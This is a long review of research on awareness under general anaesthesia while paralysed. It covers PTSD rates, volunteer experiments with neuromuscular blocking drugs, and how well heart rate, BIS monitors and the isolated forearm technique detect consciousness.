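Pandit, Wang and Andrade take their range of 0 to 70% for PTSD from a 2013 review. The upper figure comes from Leslie's study, in which five of seven patients had PTSD. *Post-Anesthesia Awareness and PTSD Risk*, a systematic review with searches up to 2025, includes eight studies and gives a range of 0 to 56%. The studies were small, and researchers differed in how they found patients, what they counted as PTSD and when they asked.

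The results probably differ mainly because of how the studies recruited patients. The 56% comes from a retrospective study of people a mean of 18 years after they were aware. Laukkala's study found no effect after almost the same delay, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference. Laukkala's group started from documented episodes, whereas a study that looks for people with a history of awareness can attract those who are still troubled by it.

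The 46 patients found among people awaiting surgery fared much better. Fifteen had later symptoms, six of them for more than two months, and only one was diagnosed with PTSD. This method has the opposite weakness, because it misses people so traumatised that they refuse further operations, and avoidance is one of the main symptoms of PTSD.

The measured rate can differ threefold in the same patients depending on the measure used. Whitlock and Avidan found 43% with one measure and 14% with another. Timing also has some effect. A study of obstetric patients found provisional PTSD in 33% of the aware women after 30 days, when some may still have been recovering.

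Leslie's group calculated a combined rate of about 15% across earlier studies, and an accompanying editorial put it at 13%. Both figures are close to the 14% from the larger matched study. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that around one in seven patients who remember being aware develop the full disorder, and that perhaps three times as many have substantial symptoms.

### Whether trauma requires paralysis

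Paralysis seems to make lasting trauma more likely. *Awareness during anesthesia* (Ghoneim, Block and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 271 published cases and found late psychological symptoms in 22%. Persistent complaints, such as disturbed sleep and fear of future anaesthetics, were associated with being unable to move and feeling helpless, but also with hearing noises and voices.

In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, Pandit (2025) makes the much stronger claim that psychological trauma after accidental awareness occurs only in patients who have received a paralysing drug. He cites NAP5 as the evidence.

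The audit's chapter on paralysing drugs, which Pandit co-wrote, gives later-harm scores for four patients who had not received these drugs. One patient had no harm, one had low harm, one moderate and one severe. Three of the four were certain or probable cases of accidental awareness. The other was the patient who needed resuscitation after a drug error, and nearly dying might explain a bad outcome. Even if that patient had one of the two worst scores, at least one of the other three had moderate or severe harm without having been paralysed.

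A moderate or severe score is not a diagnosis of PTSD. About one in six of the unaware patients in the larger matched study had symptoms above the cutoff, so a few unparalysed patients would have symptoms even if awareness had no effect on them. Four patients are also far too few to give a rate. The Swedish interview study, the best evidence for Pandit's view, has the same problem. None of its four unparalysed patients had later symptoms, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 60%.

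Pandit also cites experiments in which a cuff keeps the paralysing drug out of one arm, so that the patient can respond to commands by moving that hand. He reports that these patients have no later anxiety, even if they remember the commands. But the researchers had told them in advance that someone would speak to them during the operation, and Pandit accepts that this might explain the difference. The evidence supports "mainly" rather than his "only".

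### Awareness in emergency departments

Most people who are awake and paralysed in an operating theatre had expected to be unconscious for a planned procedure. Emergency patients who need a ventilator may also be awake and paralysed, because staff usually paralyse them to insert the breathing tube and may then be slow to give enough sedation. Fuller, Driver and colleagues (2023) report in *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder* that 20–45% of such patients receive no painkiller or sedative after the tube is in. The drug rocuronium can keep a patient paralysed for up to 150 minutes, compared with about five for suxamethonium.

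Three American studies have measured the result. In *The ED-AWARENESS Study*, Pappal, Roberts and colleagues (2021) questioned 383 patients at a hospital in St Louis after the breathing tube came out. Twenty-seven remembered being awake and paralysed. Three experts checked these accounts alongside the medical records and accepted seven as definite cases and three as possible. In *Awareness with Paralysis among Critically Ill Emergency Department Patients*, Fuller, Pappal and colleagues (2022) then used the same methods at three hospitals. The third study took place at Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis.

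The first two also measured perceived threat, a score from 0 to 21 for how vulnerable patients had felt and how far they had thought their lives were in danger. The second column below uses the narrower group of survivors who received a paralysing drug in the emergency department itself:

| Study | Aware, among all patients studied | Aware, among those paralysed in the department | Mean threat score, aware | Mean threat score, others |
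|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pappal and colleagues | 10 of 383 (2.6%) | 10 of 306 (3.3%) | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Fuller and colleagues (2022) | 13 of 388 (3.4%) | 13 of 314 (4.1%) | 15.6 | 7.7 |
| Hennepin County | – | 66 of 886 (7.4%) | – | – |

Even the lowest of these rates is more than ten times the 1 or 2 per 1,000 that interview studies of surgical patients usually find. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors often keep ventilated patients lightly sedated on purpose and expect them to remember some of their care. To count as a case, a patient had to remember the paralysis itself.

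According to earlier research, perceived threat is on the causal path to PTSD, so the higher scores are worrying, but neither study measured PTSD. Pappal's group also argue that the higher scores suggest the memories were real. This inference is weak because a false memory of being paralysed could be just as frightening.

In the first two studies, 19 of the 23 aware patients had received rocuronium. The Hennepin study found no link between awareness and rocuronium, but did find one between awareness and the patient's mental state before intubation.

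A trial called ED-AWARENESS-2 is testing whether using rocuronium less often would prevent awareness. It plans to enrol 3,090 patients at five hospitals. All five begin with their usual practice, and every six months another hospital, chosen at random, begins switching to suxamethonium as its default drug, though doctors can still choose rocuronium. Experts who do not know which drug a patient received judge whether awareness occurred, and researchers ask patients about PTSD symptoms 30 and 180 days after discharge.

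The first patient joined *The ED-AWARENESS-2 Trial* in June 2023, and the researchers originally expected to finish recruiting by September 2026. The trial's registry entry still listed it as recruiting in May 2026, with the main data collection due to end in February 2027. PlainTrial's copy of the record shows the same status in August.

The trial may settle the question about rocuronium without showing that the change of drug reduces PTSD. In their protocol, Fuller and colleagues assume that awareness will fall from 3.3% to 0.6% of patients, and that PTSD affects 45% of aware patients and 20% of the others. On those figures, PTSD across all patients would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points, far too little for a trial of this size to detect. Comparing aware patients with the rest should give better evidence on trauma. There might be about 60 aware patients, nearly twice as many as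 completed the checklist in the largest matched study of surgical patients.

### The episode and the memory of it

All these studies measure harm that comes through memory. Terror during an operation is also bad while it lasts, even if no trauma follows. In *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, Savulescu recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a person must have an operation without anaesthetic, suffers excruciating pain for several hours, and then takes a drug that erases the memory. The drug may prevent PTSD, but the person has still suffered for hours.

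Anaesthetists could face a similar choice. The bioethicist Walter Glannon, quoted in MJA InSight+ (2014), thinks an anaesthetist who finds a patient unexpectedly awake might be justified in giving a drug to block the memory, even without consent, if the drug were safe and effective. Pandit, Wang and Andrade think it is probably more important to talk to the patient reassuringly. Reassurance can reduce fear during the episode as well as harm afterwards, whereas amnesia can only reduce the later harm.

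Distress during surgery and the trauma that follows can be months apart. Aaen, a patient who published an account of being aware during a Caesarean section, forgot where she was during the operation and believed she was being raped. She recalled the experience only gradually over the following months. An interviewer who spoke to her in the first days might have recorded neither awareness nor distress, though she had experienced both.

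Most patients who respond to commands under anaesthesia never remember doing so. *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia – a narrative review* (2018) reported no evidence that these forgotten episodes had psychological consequences. Even if they cause no later harm, the patients may have been distressed at the time. An emulation that formed no lasting memories might likewise never develop anything like PTSD, however bad its experience had been.

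## Experiments on awake volunteers given paralysing drugs

A few researchers have had themselves or their colleagues paralysed while fully awake. These volunteers were not having surgery, had no anaesthetic that could impair their memory, and knew what was about to happen. Some were still badly frightened, while others found complete paralysis no worse than lying still.

### An anaesthetist takes curare

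In the 1940s, anaesthetists began using curare, a South American arrow poison, to relax muscles during surgery. At first it was unclear whether the drug also dulled pain or consciousness, because a patient given enough of it could not show what they felt. Scott Smith, an American anaesthetist, settled the question by taking it himself. He and his colleagues describe the experiment in *The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine* (1947). Smith received d-tubocurarine, curare's purified active ingredient, at about two and a half times the dose that stops breathing, and his colleagues ventilated his lungs until it wore off.

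Smith never lost consciousness. His senses stayed clear, he still felt pain, and he remembered the experience afterwards. One subject was enough to test whether the drug abolished consciousness or pain, because such a large dose should have done so if it could.

Smith found complete paralysis unpleasant, though one subject is far too few to show how it usually feels. He felt short of breath even though he was getting enough air. He could not swallow, so saliva collected in his throat and he felt he was choking. In his 2025 paper on movement and awareness, Pandit describes Smith's feelings as traumatic, but the only word he quotes from the original is "uneasiness", which is much milder.

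### Two readings of one experiment

Topulos, Lansing and Banzett published a second account, *The experience of complete neuromuscular blockade in awake humans*, in 1993. Later writers have used it to support opposite conclusions. In the national audit, Pandit, Wang and Andrade cited it as evidence that paralysis need not distress people who expect and understand it, although feeling unable to breathe usually does. In 2025 Pandit, writing alone, cited it as evidence that trying to move while completely paralysed is distressing.

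Both claims could be true. A volunteer might lie calmly under complete block and become upset only when trying to move or when short of air. But the experiment cannot show that people stay calm because they expect the paralysis. That would require a comparison group who had not been warned, and no ethics committee would allow one.

People whose limbs are tired or partly paralysed often say that moving takes enormous effort. One explanation is that the feeling comes from the command the brain sends out, not from sensors in the muscle. If so, someone who is completely paralysed and trying as hard as possible to move should feel it too. Lansing and Banzett tested this in *What do fully paralyzed awake humans feel when they attempt to move?* (1993). They paralysed four awake people and asked them to breathe in, and to contract their hand muscles, with maximum force. When questioned after they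 had recovered, none described great effort, heaviness or a sense of exerting force.

The volunteers were asked about effort, so their answers do not rule out fear. But the answers are evidence against the idea that a paralysed person feels as if they are straining against a great weight. They may also help explain why many of the paralysed patients in the audit never described being unable to move.

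The audit's exception for breathing has better support. In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (1990), Banzett, Lansing and colleagues at the same laboratory showed that complete paralysis does not abolish the urge to breathe. This contradicted a common view that breathlessness requires the breathing muscles to contract. Supporters of that view had pointed to earlier volunteers who tolerated long breath-holds while paralysed with curare. *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* describes an experiment in which another group paralysed three fully conscious people and let carbon dioxide build up in their blood while they rated their discomfort on a ten-point scale. In both experiments the researchers provoked breathlessness on purpose, so the discomfort they measured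 is a poor guide to how paralysis feels when a machine supplies enough air.

### Ten anaesthesia professionals in Cairns

The fullest descriptions come from an experiment at Cairns Base Hospital in Australia. Peter Schuller and his colleagues tested whether a common brain monitor would show that a paralysed person was awake, and it often did not. They enrolled ten volunteers, all anaesthesia professionals, between September and November 2013.

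The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *B-AWAKE* (2013), describes two sessions for each volunteer, at least two weeks apart. In the first, the volunteer would receive 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of suxamethonium and wait for it to wear off. In the second, they would receive 0.7 milligrams per kilogram of rocuronium, which the team would reverse with sugammadex. Volunteers had to be healthy, be between 25 and 60, and have had at least one uneventful anaesthetic. During each session a cuff kept the drug out of one forearm, which let the volunteer answer questions with hand signals.

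The monitor readings were published in 2015, and the volunteers' own accounts followed in a three-page commentary by Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024), *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a review written for anaesthetists, quotes from it. Anxiety was common, and one volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die". Suxamethonium made the whole body feel profoundly heavy, while rocuronium could feel exactly like lying comfortably at rest.

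The drugs may account for some of that contrast, because only suxamethonium makes the muscles twitch before paralysing them. Its effect is so obvious that the researchers saw no point in disguising it with a placebo. But they also planned to give everyone suxamethonium first. By the time the volunteers received rocuronium, they had already been completely paralysed once without harm, which would make most people calmer. Giving half of them rocuronium first could have separated the two explanations.

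Schuller and colleagues argue that if a fully informed anaesthetist can panic within seconds, the experience must be far worse for a patient who has no idea what has happened and no way to control it. This argument is partly persuasive. Knowing about the drug clearly did not protect everyone, which is evidence against the view that distress depends entirely on surprise or misunderstanding. However, anaesthetists also know better than most people how quickly a paralysed person dies if ventilation fails, so their training might frighten them as well as reassure them.

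The reports of comfort are as important as the reports of panic because they mean that paralysis, unlike a burn, has no single unpleasant sensation attached to it. Healthy people also lie motionless on a sofa without minding it.

### Partial block

Many more volunteers have taken a dose too small to paralyse them completely. Researchers usually measure partial paralysis by sending four quick electrical pulses to a nerve at the wrist and comparing the strength of the thumb's last twitch with that of its first. This train-of-four ratio is 1 in a person with normal strength and falls as the paralysis deepens.

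Pandit writes that partial block has caused volunteers little or no distress. He uses this to argue that the brain becomes more aroused as paralysis deepens, and that complete paralysis is therefore the worst case. He again concedes that preparation might explain the difference.

The studies are less reassuring than he suggests. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes a 1989 experiment in which Pavlin, Holle and Schoene gave d-tubocurarine to six people, including themselves. They continued until the volunteers' throat muscles were so weak that the airway began to close and they needed help to keep it open. The diaphragm still worked well, and the carbon dioxide in the volunteers' breath stayed normal. Even this partial paralysis made them anxious, because the airway was partly blocked and they had difficulty swallowing their own secretions. Smith had complained of much the same thing in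 1947.

The most recent evidence comes from *Recovery of the Acute Hypoxic Ventilatory Response*, in which Snoek, van Lemmen and colleagues (2025) in Leiden, the Netherlands, studied how rocuronium affects the reflex that makes people breathe harder when oxygen runs low. They infused the drug slowly until a volunteer saw double, could not hold a leg up for ten seconds, or could not grip a wooden tongue depressor between the teeth. They tried to stop before the volunteer had any trouble swallowing.

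Of the 37 people who enrolled, four withdrew because of discomfort with the first dose of the drug. Two others had a panic reaction, and the researchers reversed the block early and replaced them. So roughly one volunteer in six found a partial block intolerable, even though the researchers had turned away anyone with a history of anxiety. The researchers kept the data from 32 experiments and discarded the data from ten others because the volunteer's breathing response had risen when it should have fallen. They attributed the rise to discomfort or anxiety caused by the electrical pulses or the feeling of weakness.

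The Leiden experiment was unpleasant for reasons besides paralysis. The volunteers repeatedly breathed air so low in oxygen that their blood saturation fell to about 80%, and the first five found the day long and physically demanding. Many stopped early. The team then shortened the protocol and adjusted the dose according to symptoms instead of aiming for a target train-of-four ratio. After that, nobody became weaker than intended, and fewer people dropped out. Greater weakness may have caused the earlier dropouts, but the shorter day could also explain the improvement.

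This study is awkward for Pandit's argument because the main volunteer experiment he cites for "little or no" distress is an earlier one by the same Leiden group. It also casts doubt on the idea of a single scale from no block to complete block. Volunteers with the same symptoms had train-of-four ratios anywhere from 0.13 to 0.97, so the ratio measured at the thumb is a poor guide to how weak a person feels. A partial block may also be more frightening than a complete one in one respect, because a partially paralysed person usually has to keep their own airway open with failing muscles, while a machine breathes for a completely paralysed volunteer.

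Systematic records of the volunteers' feelings would help, but most of these studies had other aims. In *Relationship between Normalized Adductor Pollicis*, twelve young adults stayed awake so that no anaesthetic would interfere with the measurements. The researchers tested whether they could swallow, speak, clench their teeth, raise their heads and keep their eyes open. *Relationship of the Train-of-four Fade Ratio to Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (1997) used ten volunteers to investigate what a mild neuromuscular block feels like, because there was still little information about this. A study that measures grip strength and double vision can easily miss a volunteer's fear unless somebody stops the experiment.

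### Losing the last hand

In nearly all the experiments where volunteers described complete paralysis in detail, they could still communicate. An exception is a series at Flinders University in Adelaide between 2006 and 2008. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the brain recordings from that series in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade*.

Ten people volunteered, at first medically qualified associates of the research group and later people interested in its work. They practised tolerating a laryngeal mask, with anaesthetic gel to numb the throat. Four could not bear having it inserted while awake and did not continue. The remaining five men and one woman, aged 40 to 73, sat with their legs supported in a metal-screened room. One anaesthetist stayed inside and another watched from outside.

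The team addressed the two things that had troubled Smith by giving volunteers a drug to dry up saliva before the experiment and adjusting the ventilator according to their hand signals until the breaths felt comfortable. A cuff kept the paralysing drug, cisatracurium, out of one arm. The volunteers lay completely paralysed apart from that hand for up to 18 minutes while they worked through a set of mental tasks.

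A cuff tight enough to keep out the drug also stops blood flow, and eventually the hand stops working. When the volunteers' arms could not tolerate the cuff any longer, the researchers deflated it. They then gave propofol to keep the volunteers comfortable with the mask in place until the paralysis could be reversed. Between losing the use of the hand and feeling the propofol, each volunteer was awake, had no anaesthetic in the blood and could not signal to anyone. Smith must have been in the same position once his own paralysis was complete, since the isolated forearm technique dates only from the 1970s.

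All six volunteers completed the experiment, which is some evidence that prepared people can bear a short period without any output. It is weak evidence about how the period felt, because Halder and colleagues were interested in brain signals and a volunteer who could no longer signal could not have withdrawn. The four people who had left at the mask stage might also have found the paralysis hardest.

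Having a usable hand probably matters a great deal, because a volunteer who can ask for a deeper breath, or ask to stop, is not helpless in the way a patient is. Pandit mentions a patient whom the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall kept largely awake but paralysed through an operation in the 1970s, "conversing" with her through her free hand. Pandit presumes that this, together with constant reassurance, spared her any trauma. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't separate the effect of the hand from that of the reassurance in her case, or from that of expert knowledge in the Cairns volunteers. No experiment has compared volunteers who could signal with similar volunteers who could not.

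### From volunteers to patients

These experiments, which involved no surgery or anaesthetic, show that paralysis can frighten a person who is in no pain and knows exactly what is going on, a question that patient reports leave open. The audit's drug-error cases had already shown that paralysis can be frightening without severe pain, but most of those patients had no warning. The Cairns volunteers had consented weeks or months ahead, knew the drug and the dose, and worked with both every day.

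The calm volunteers are harder to interpret, because almost everything about them made distress less likely than in a patient. They had chosen to take part, and researchers had screened out people who were unwell or, in Leiden, had ever suffered from anxiety. In Cairns, researchers also accepted only people who had previously had an anaesthetic without problems. The volunteers trusted the colleagues ventilating them. In several cases they were the researchers themselves, and people who design an experiment on themselves may be slow to admit that it was unbearable. Their calm shows that complete paralysis can be tolerable under very favourable conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary people would tolerate it.

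Too few volunteers have been studied to make an estimate in any case. Smith, the four subjects of the effort study, the three whose carbon dioxide rose, the ten in Cairns and the six at Flinders add up to 24 people. The review for anaesthetists adds three researchers who paralysed themselves with suxamethonium in 2003 to test an earlier version of the brain monitor. These 27 may include someone who took part twice.

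All the volunteers also knew that the paralysis would end within minutes, or an hour or so at most. Some patients in the audit believed they would never move again. Researchers cannot reproduce that belief in volunteers, because informed consent requires telling them that the drug wears off.

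## Detecting awareness in people who cannot move

The brain monitor tested in Cairns often failed to show that the paralysed volunteers were awake. Anaesthetists can also look for bodily signs of stress, or keep the paralysing drug out of one arm and ask the patient to squeeze with that hand. The squeeze test has detected awareness far more often than interviews after surgery.

### Heart rate and blood pressure

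*Awareness during anesthesia* reviewed 271 published cases and found a fast heart rate reported in only 20%, though an anaesthetist might expect one in a paralysed patient who is awake and frightened. Movement was reported in 14% and high blood pressure in 18%, so at least 62% of the cases had no report of either a fast heart rate or high blood pressure. Pandit and colleagues also cite Domino's analysis of 61 malpractice claims, in which 15% of patients had high blood pressure, 7% had a fast heart rate and only one moved.

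A worked example shows how little a normal pulse tells the anaesthetist. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 patients are aware, which is the upper end of the usual interview estimate, and that 20% of them have a fast heart rate. The calculation also needs the proportion of unconscious patients who have one. Case reports of awareness cannot supply that figure, so assume it is 10%:

| | Fast heart rate | No fast heart rate | Total |
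|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not aware | 9,980 | 89,820 | 99,800 |

The chance that a patient without a fast heart rate is aware is then

160 ÷ (160 + 89,820) = 0.18%

Before checking the pulse, the anaesthetist could put the chance of awareness at 2 in 1,000. A normal pulse lowers it to 1.8 in 1,000, and a fast pulse raises it to about 4 in 1,000. Even among patients with a fast pulse, then, only about 1 in 250 would be aware.

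The assumption that 10% of unconscious patients have a fast heart rate does not affect the conclusion much. If none did, a normal heart rate would still lower the chance of awareness only to 1.6 in 1,000, because most aware patients have a normal heart rate too. If 20% did, heart rate would give no information about awareness. Even if awareness were strongly suspected, a normal heart rate would not help much. With the original 10%, it would lower a 50% chance of awareness to 47%.

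The published cases probably make bodily signs of awareness look less reliable than they are. An anaesthetist who sees a racing pulse will often give more anaesthetic, which may end the episode before the patient forms a memory of it. Published episodes are therefore more likely to be those that gave no warning. Some case reports may also have left out the patient's heart rate.

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) tested patients during anaesthesia and found a stronger link. Half of the patients who responded to commands had signs of stress such as a raised pulse, compared with 2.4% of the others. If those figures are right, checking for these signs would miss half of the responders, and finding none would roughly halve the chance that a patient was conscious, from 4.6% to 2.4%. However, the reported significance level (*P* = 0.03) is much too weak for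 a gap that large among all 260 patients, so the percentages probably come from a small subset.

### The brain monitor's number

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Most anaesthetic drugs change the pattern in recognisable ways, usually by slowing it. Reading the raw trace takes training, so manufacturers sell monitors that convert it into a processed EEG index from 0 to 100. The best-tested index is the bispectral index (BIS), which combines several features of the trace, including how waves of different frequencies line up. Anaesthetists usually aim for a BIS between 40 and 60 during surgery. An awake person normally has a BIS in the nineties.

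A low number can have other causes. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, the sequel to the review for anaesthetists, gives the example of two people who both have a reading of 60. One is anaesthetised and the other is in natural sleep, so a scalpel would wake only the second. The drug also matters, because nitrous oxide has a considerable anaesthetic effect but hardly changes the EEG, and ketamine produces an unusual pattern that the formulas do not allow for.

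Paralysing drugs cause a further problem because they tend to lower the index. The electrodes sit on the forehead, above muscles that produce electrical activity. Much of this activity has the same frequencies as fast brain waves, so it tends to raise the index until a paralysing drug removes it.

Messner, Beese and colleagues (2003), in *The bispectral index declines during neuromuscular block in fully awake persons*, tested the effect on three members of their own team, using only paralysing drugs. As the muscle signal disappeared, the index fell from 96 or 97 to lows ranging from 9 to 64, and it rose again as the paralysis wore off. A reading of 9 would normally suggest that a patient had received far too much anaesthetic.

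The Cairns team repeated the experiment with two newer versions of the monitor. The index fell to a median of 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium. It dropped to about 80 almost at once, fell sharply again several minutes later, and did not recover until the volunteers could move. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes.

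These results are less alarming than Messner's, because an anaesthetist who saw a reading of 66 or 73 during an operation should suspect that the patient was too lightly anaesthetised. But at times the readings from a fully awake person were well inside the recommended range.

Other monitors have the same weakness. Schuller later played the Cairns recordings into an Entropy monitor, which analyses the EEG quite differently, and the readings again fell to levels expected under anaesthesia. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025) did the same with a third device, which gives one index for consciousness and another for how strongly the patient is likely to respond to pain. The consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 recordings of awake paralysis, and the pain index did so in 11. During paralysis,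 42% of the consciousness readings were in the range that supposedly indicates anaesthesia.

### Whether the index depends on muscle

Messner and Schuller both conclude that the monitors need muscle activity to recognise an awake person. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* disputes this. The manufacturer has never fully disclosed the BIS formula, but Connor reconstructed it in 2023 and found no step that deliberately uses muscle activity. Further evidence against this dependence comes from studies by Dahaba and by Greif, in which giving the paralysing drug mivacurium to people already under propofol hardly changed the index.

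Neither objection is very strong. A formula with no separate input for muscle can still count muscle activity as fast brain waves, and Connor accepts that paralysis may lower the index. In the mivacurium studies, propofol had already lowered the index to between 40 and 50. In Greif's study, it had also reduced the forehead muscle signal from 47 to 27 decibels, which left little for the paralysing drug to remove. These experiments suggest that paralysis does not distort the reading when a person is unconscious, but they cannot rule out distortion when the person is conscious.

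The Cairns experiment is better evidence on that question because the researchers also recorded a conventional 22-channel EEG. When the paralysing drug took effect, signals from muscles and eye movements disappeared from the EEG, but the brain activity it recorded did not change. The index fell anyway, so the monitor's high reading in an awake person depends partly on muscle activity.

According to *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia*, a few patients have squeezed a hand on command while their EEG showed the slow waves and spindles that normally indicate enough inhaled anaesthetic. One possible reason is that the electrodes cover only the front of the brain. Manufacturers place them on the forehead because it has no hair.

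The 2017 study found the same overlap in ordinary practice. After the breathing tube went in, the index averaged 52 in patients who responded to commands and 43 in those who did not. The responders' average was still within the range that anaesthetists aim for.

An index tested on people who can move may partly measure movement without anyone noticing. Schuller and colleagues warn that studies of Conox in unparalysed patients can therefore mislead anaesthetists who use it on paralysed ones. A measure of distress developed on animals or emulations that can act would need checking for the same problem before anyone used it on an emulation that cannot act.

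### Whether monitoring prevents awareness

A flawed monitor might still prevent some awareness. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* counts at least six trials in which BIS monitoring reduced the number of patients who remembered their surgery. None of these trials excluded paralysing drugs, and most patients in the B-aware trial received one. The index must therefore provide some useful information even when patients are paralysed.

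*Median Nerve Stimulation Based BCI* (Rimbert, Riff and colleagues, 2019) cites other trials in which the monitors did no better than watching for clinical signs or measuring the anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath. Two trials led by Michael Avidan compared BIS with an alarm that sounded when the level of exhaled anaesthetic fell too low. The alarm already guards against a lapse in the gas supply, so a brain monitor has less to add. But the alarm can't help when the patient receives only intravenous drugs, because there is no gas to measure.

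Awareness is also so rare that even large trials contain few cases. If monitoring halved the rate from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, a trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily miss a real benefit or exaggerate one.

All these trials counted remembered episodes. Results differed in studies that asked patients to respond during the operation. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 such studies. Once surgery was under way, 66 of 124 patients (53%) responded when anaesthetists used a brain monitor to guide the dose, compared with 142 of 542 (26%) when they did not.

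Monitoring may not have caused the difference, because the patients came from separate studies with different drugs. In three of the four monitored groups, the researchers kept the index between 55 and 70, at or above the top of the recommended range. Two of those groups received doses near the lower end of normal practice. An anaesthetist using a monitor can respond to a high index by giving more anaesthetic, or to a low one by giving less. If the low reading is wrong, giving less could leave the patient awake.

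### Asking the patient to squeeze

The isolated forearm technique lets a paralysed patient show awareness by squeezing a hand, so the anaesthetist doesn't have to infer it from an indirect sign. Michael Tunstall introduced it to detect awareness during Caesarean sections. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to above the patient's blood pressure. The drug then reaches the rest of the body but not the muscles below the cuff. Once it has left the bloodstream, the anaesthetist can let the cuff down. Electrical pulses to the nerves of each hand confirm that only the hand on the cuffed arm still works. Someone then speaks to the patient by name or takes the working hand, and asks for a squeeze. They might also ask the patient to squeeze twice if anything hurts.

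The 2017 study tried this in routine practice at six hospitals, soon after the breathing tube went in. Richard Lennertz, Robert Sanders and their colleagues then tested younger adults, aged 18 to 40, at ten hospitals in six countries. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) summarises their results, which appeared in a journal issue the following year. The table compares both with the 22 studies, one of which was the 2017 study itself:

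| | Patients tested | Responded | Signalled pain | Later recalled surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 study | 260 | 12 (4.6%) | 5 of 12 | 0 of 253 |
| Lennertz's study | 338 | 37 (11%) | nearly half | 1 of 338 |
| Linassi and colleagues | 1,131 | 393 (35%) | – | 30 of 485 |

The 35% figure is a poor guide to ordinary surgery. Without the 2017 study, it would be 44%. Many of the smaller studies involved Caesarean sections, and Linassi and colleagues judged 16 of the 34 drug combinations to be light anaesthesia. Results ranged from none of 68 patients with one combination to 47 of 50 with another. The two multicentre studies are a better guide to current practice, but they tested patients only around the time of intubation, so they would have missed anyone who became conscious later.

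The high rate in young adults may be partly due to how anaesthetists prepare for intubation. Some give a single dose of hypnotic, then the paralysing drug, and wait for the muscles to relax. The hypnotic may be wearing off by the time the tube goes in. In Lennertz's study, continuous anaesthesia during this wait cut the odds of a response by more than half. Women responded a little over twice as often as men (13% against 6%). The university describes this as three times the risk, which is a loose reading of an odds ratio of 2.7.

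To check whether the squeezes were only twitches, Lennertz's team spoke nonsense to the patients as well as commands. Thirteen patients squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the opposite. Random movements should have produced about equal numbers, so some patients were evidently following the instruction. The four who squeezed after the nonsense suggest that a minority of the apparent responses were not responses to the command.

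The technique can also miss conscious patients. Linassi and colleagues point out that a patient may hear the command but be too weak to squeeze, particularly if the cuff is on the less-used arm. They suggest recording electrical activity in the forearm muscles, which might reveal an attempt too weak for the examiner to feel. A dreaming patient is also conscious but may not hear the command.

### Consciousness that leaves no memory

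None of the patients in the two multicentre studies remembered the commands, but with 12 responders in one study and 37 in the other, the groups were too small to show that such memories never form. The result from the larger group is compatible with up to about 10% of responders remembering. Responding is still clearly much more common than remembering, since a response rate of 4.6% is 23 to 46 times the 1 or 2 per 1,000 that interviews usually find.

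How much patients remember depends on the drugs. In one study that Linassi's team included, researchers kept the index between 60 and 70. Thirty-seven of 56 patients responded, and nine later recalled surgery. In another, 23 of 32 patients given midazolam and alfentanil could respond during surgery, but only three remembered any of it. The researchers called this "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

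The University of Sydney presents the absence of recall as reassuring. It is probably reassuring about the risk of later trauma, but not about the pain that nearly half of the responders in Lennertz's study indicated. Patients can also use the double squeeze only to report pain, not fear.

### What a response means

Linassi's group treat a squeeze on command as a sign that the patient is conscious of the outside world, and they call the technique the gold standard for detecting such consciousness in paralysed patients. Pandit is more cautious. He thinks anaesthesia can produce a range of mental states between full wakefulness and unconsciousness, and that patients in some of these states can respond without being awake in the ordinary sense. He has called this in-between condition "dysanaesthesia".

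His main evidence is that patients hardly ever use the free hand to get help, as a fully awake patient who felt a surgeon cutting surely would. In the studies he reviews, patients lay still until someone spoke to them, and then moved their fingers as asked. About 11% made jerky movements, which did not always coincide with anything painful.

Pandit also thinks it odd that unparalysed patients show the reverse pattern. They often move during surgery, but in two studies of 300 such patients none moved on command, even though the anaesthetic was fairly light. He thinks this supports his view that paralysis arouses the brain.

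There are simpler explanations. Most of the multicentre responses came just after intubation, a powerful stimulus, and patients who breathe for themselves usually do not have a tube in the windpipe. Unparalysed patients also move when they are too lightly anaesthetised, which prompts the anaesthetist to give more anaesthetic, so few of them may stay in the state where a paralysed patient would answer. Pandit himself suggests that spontaneous signals are lacking because researchers repeat the commands so often that patients have little time to move in between.

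The double squeeze for pain is difficult to explain without some consciousness. The patient has to understand a conditional instruction, notice whether anything hurts, and squeeze the right number of times. An occasional double squeeze could be accidental, but accidents are unlikely to account for nearly half of the responders. It seems reasonable to regard most of these patients as conscious to some degree, though this leaves open how clearly they understood their situation or how much they minded it. Pryor and Veselis (2017) subtitled their editorial *Isolated Forearm Test* "Replicated, Relevant, and Unexplained", which is still a fair description of the finding.

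The ability to answer is evidently separate from the tendency to speak up, and someone could lose one before the other. Researchers who study sedation usually give commands and note when the person stops obeying. Scientific American's *Consciousness Is a Continuum, and Scientists Are Starting to Measure It* describes a newer method that tracks actions people begin without prompting.

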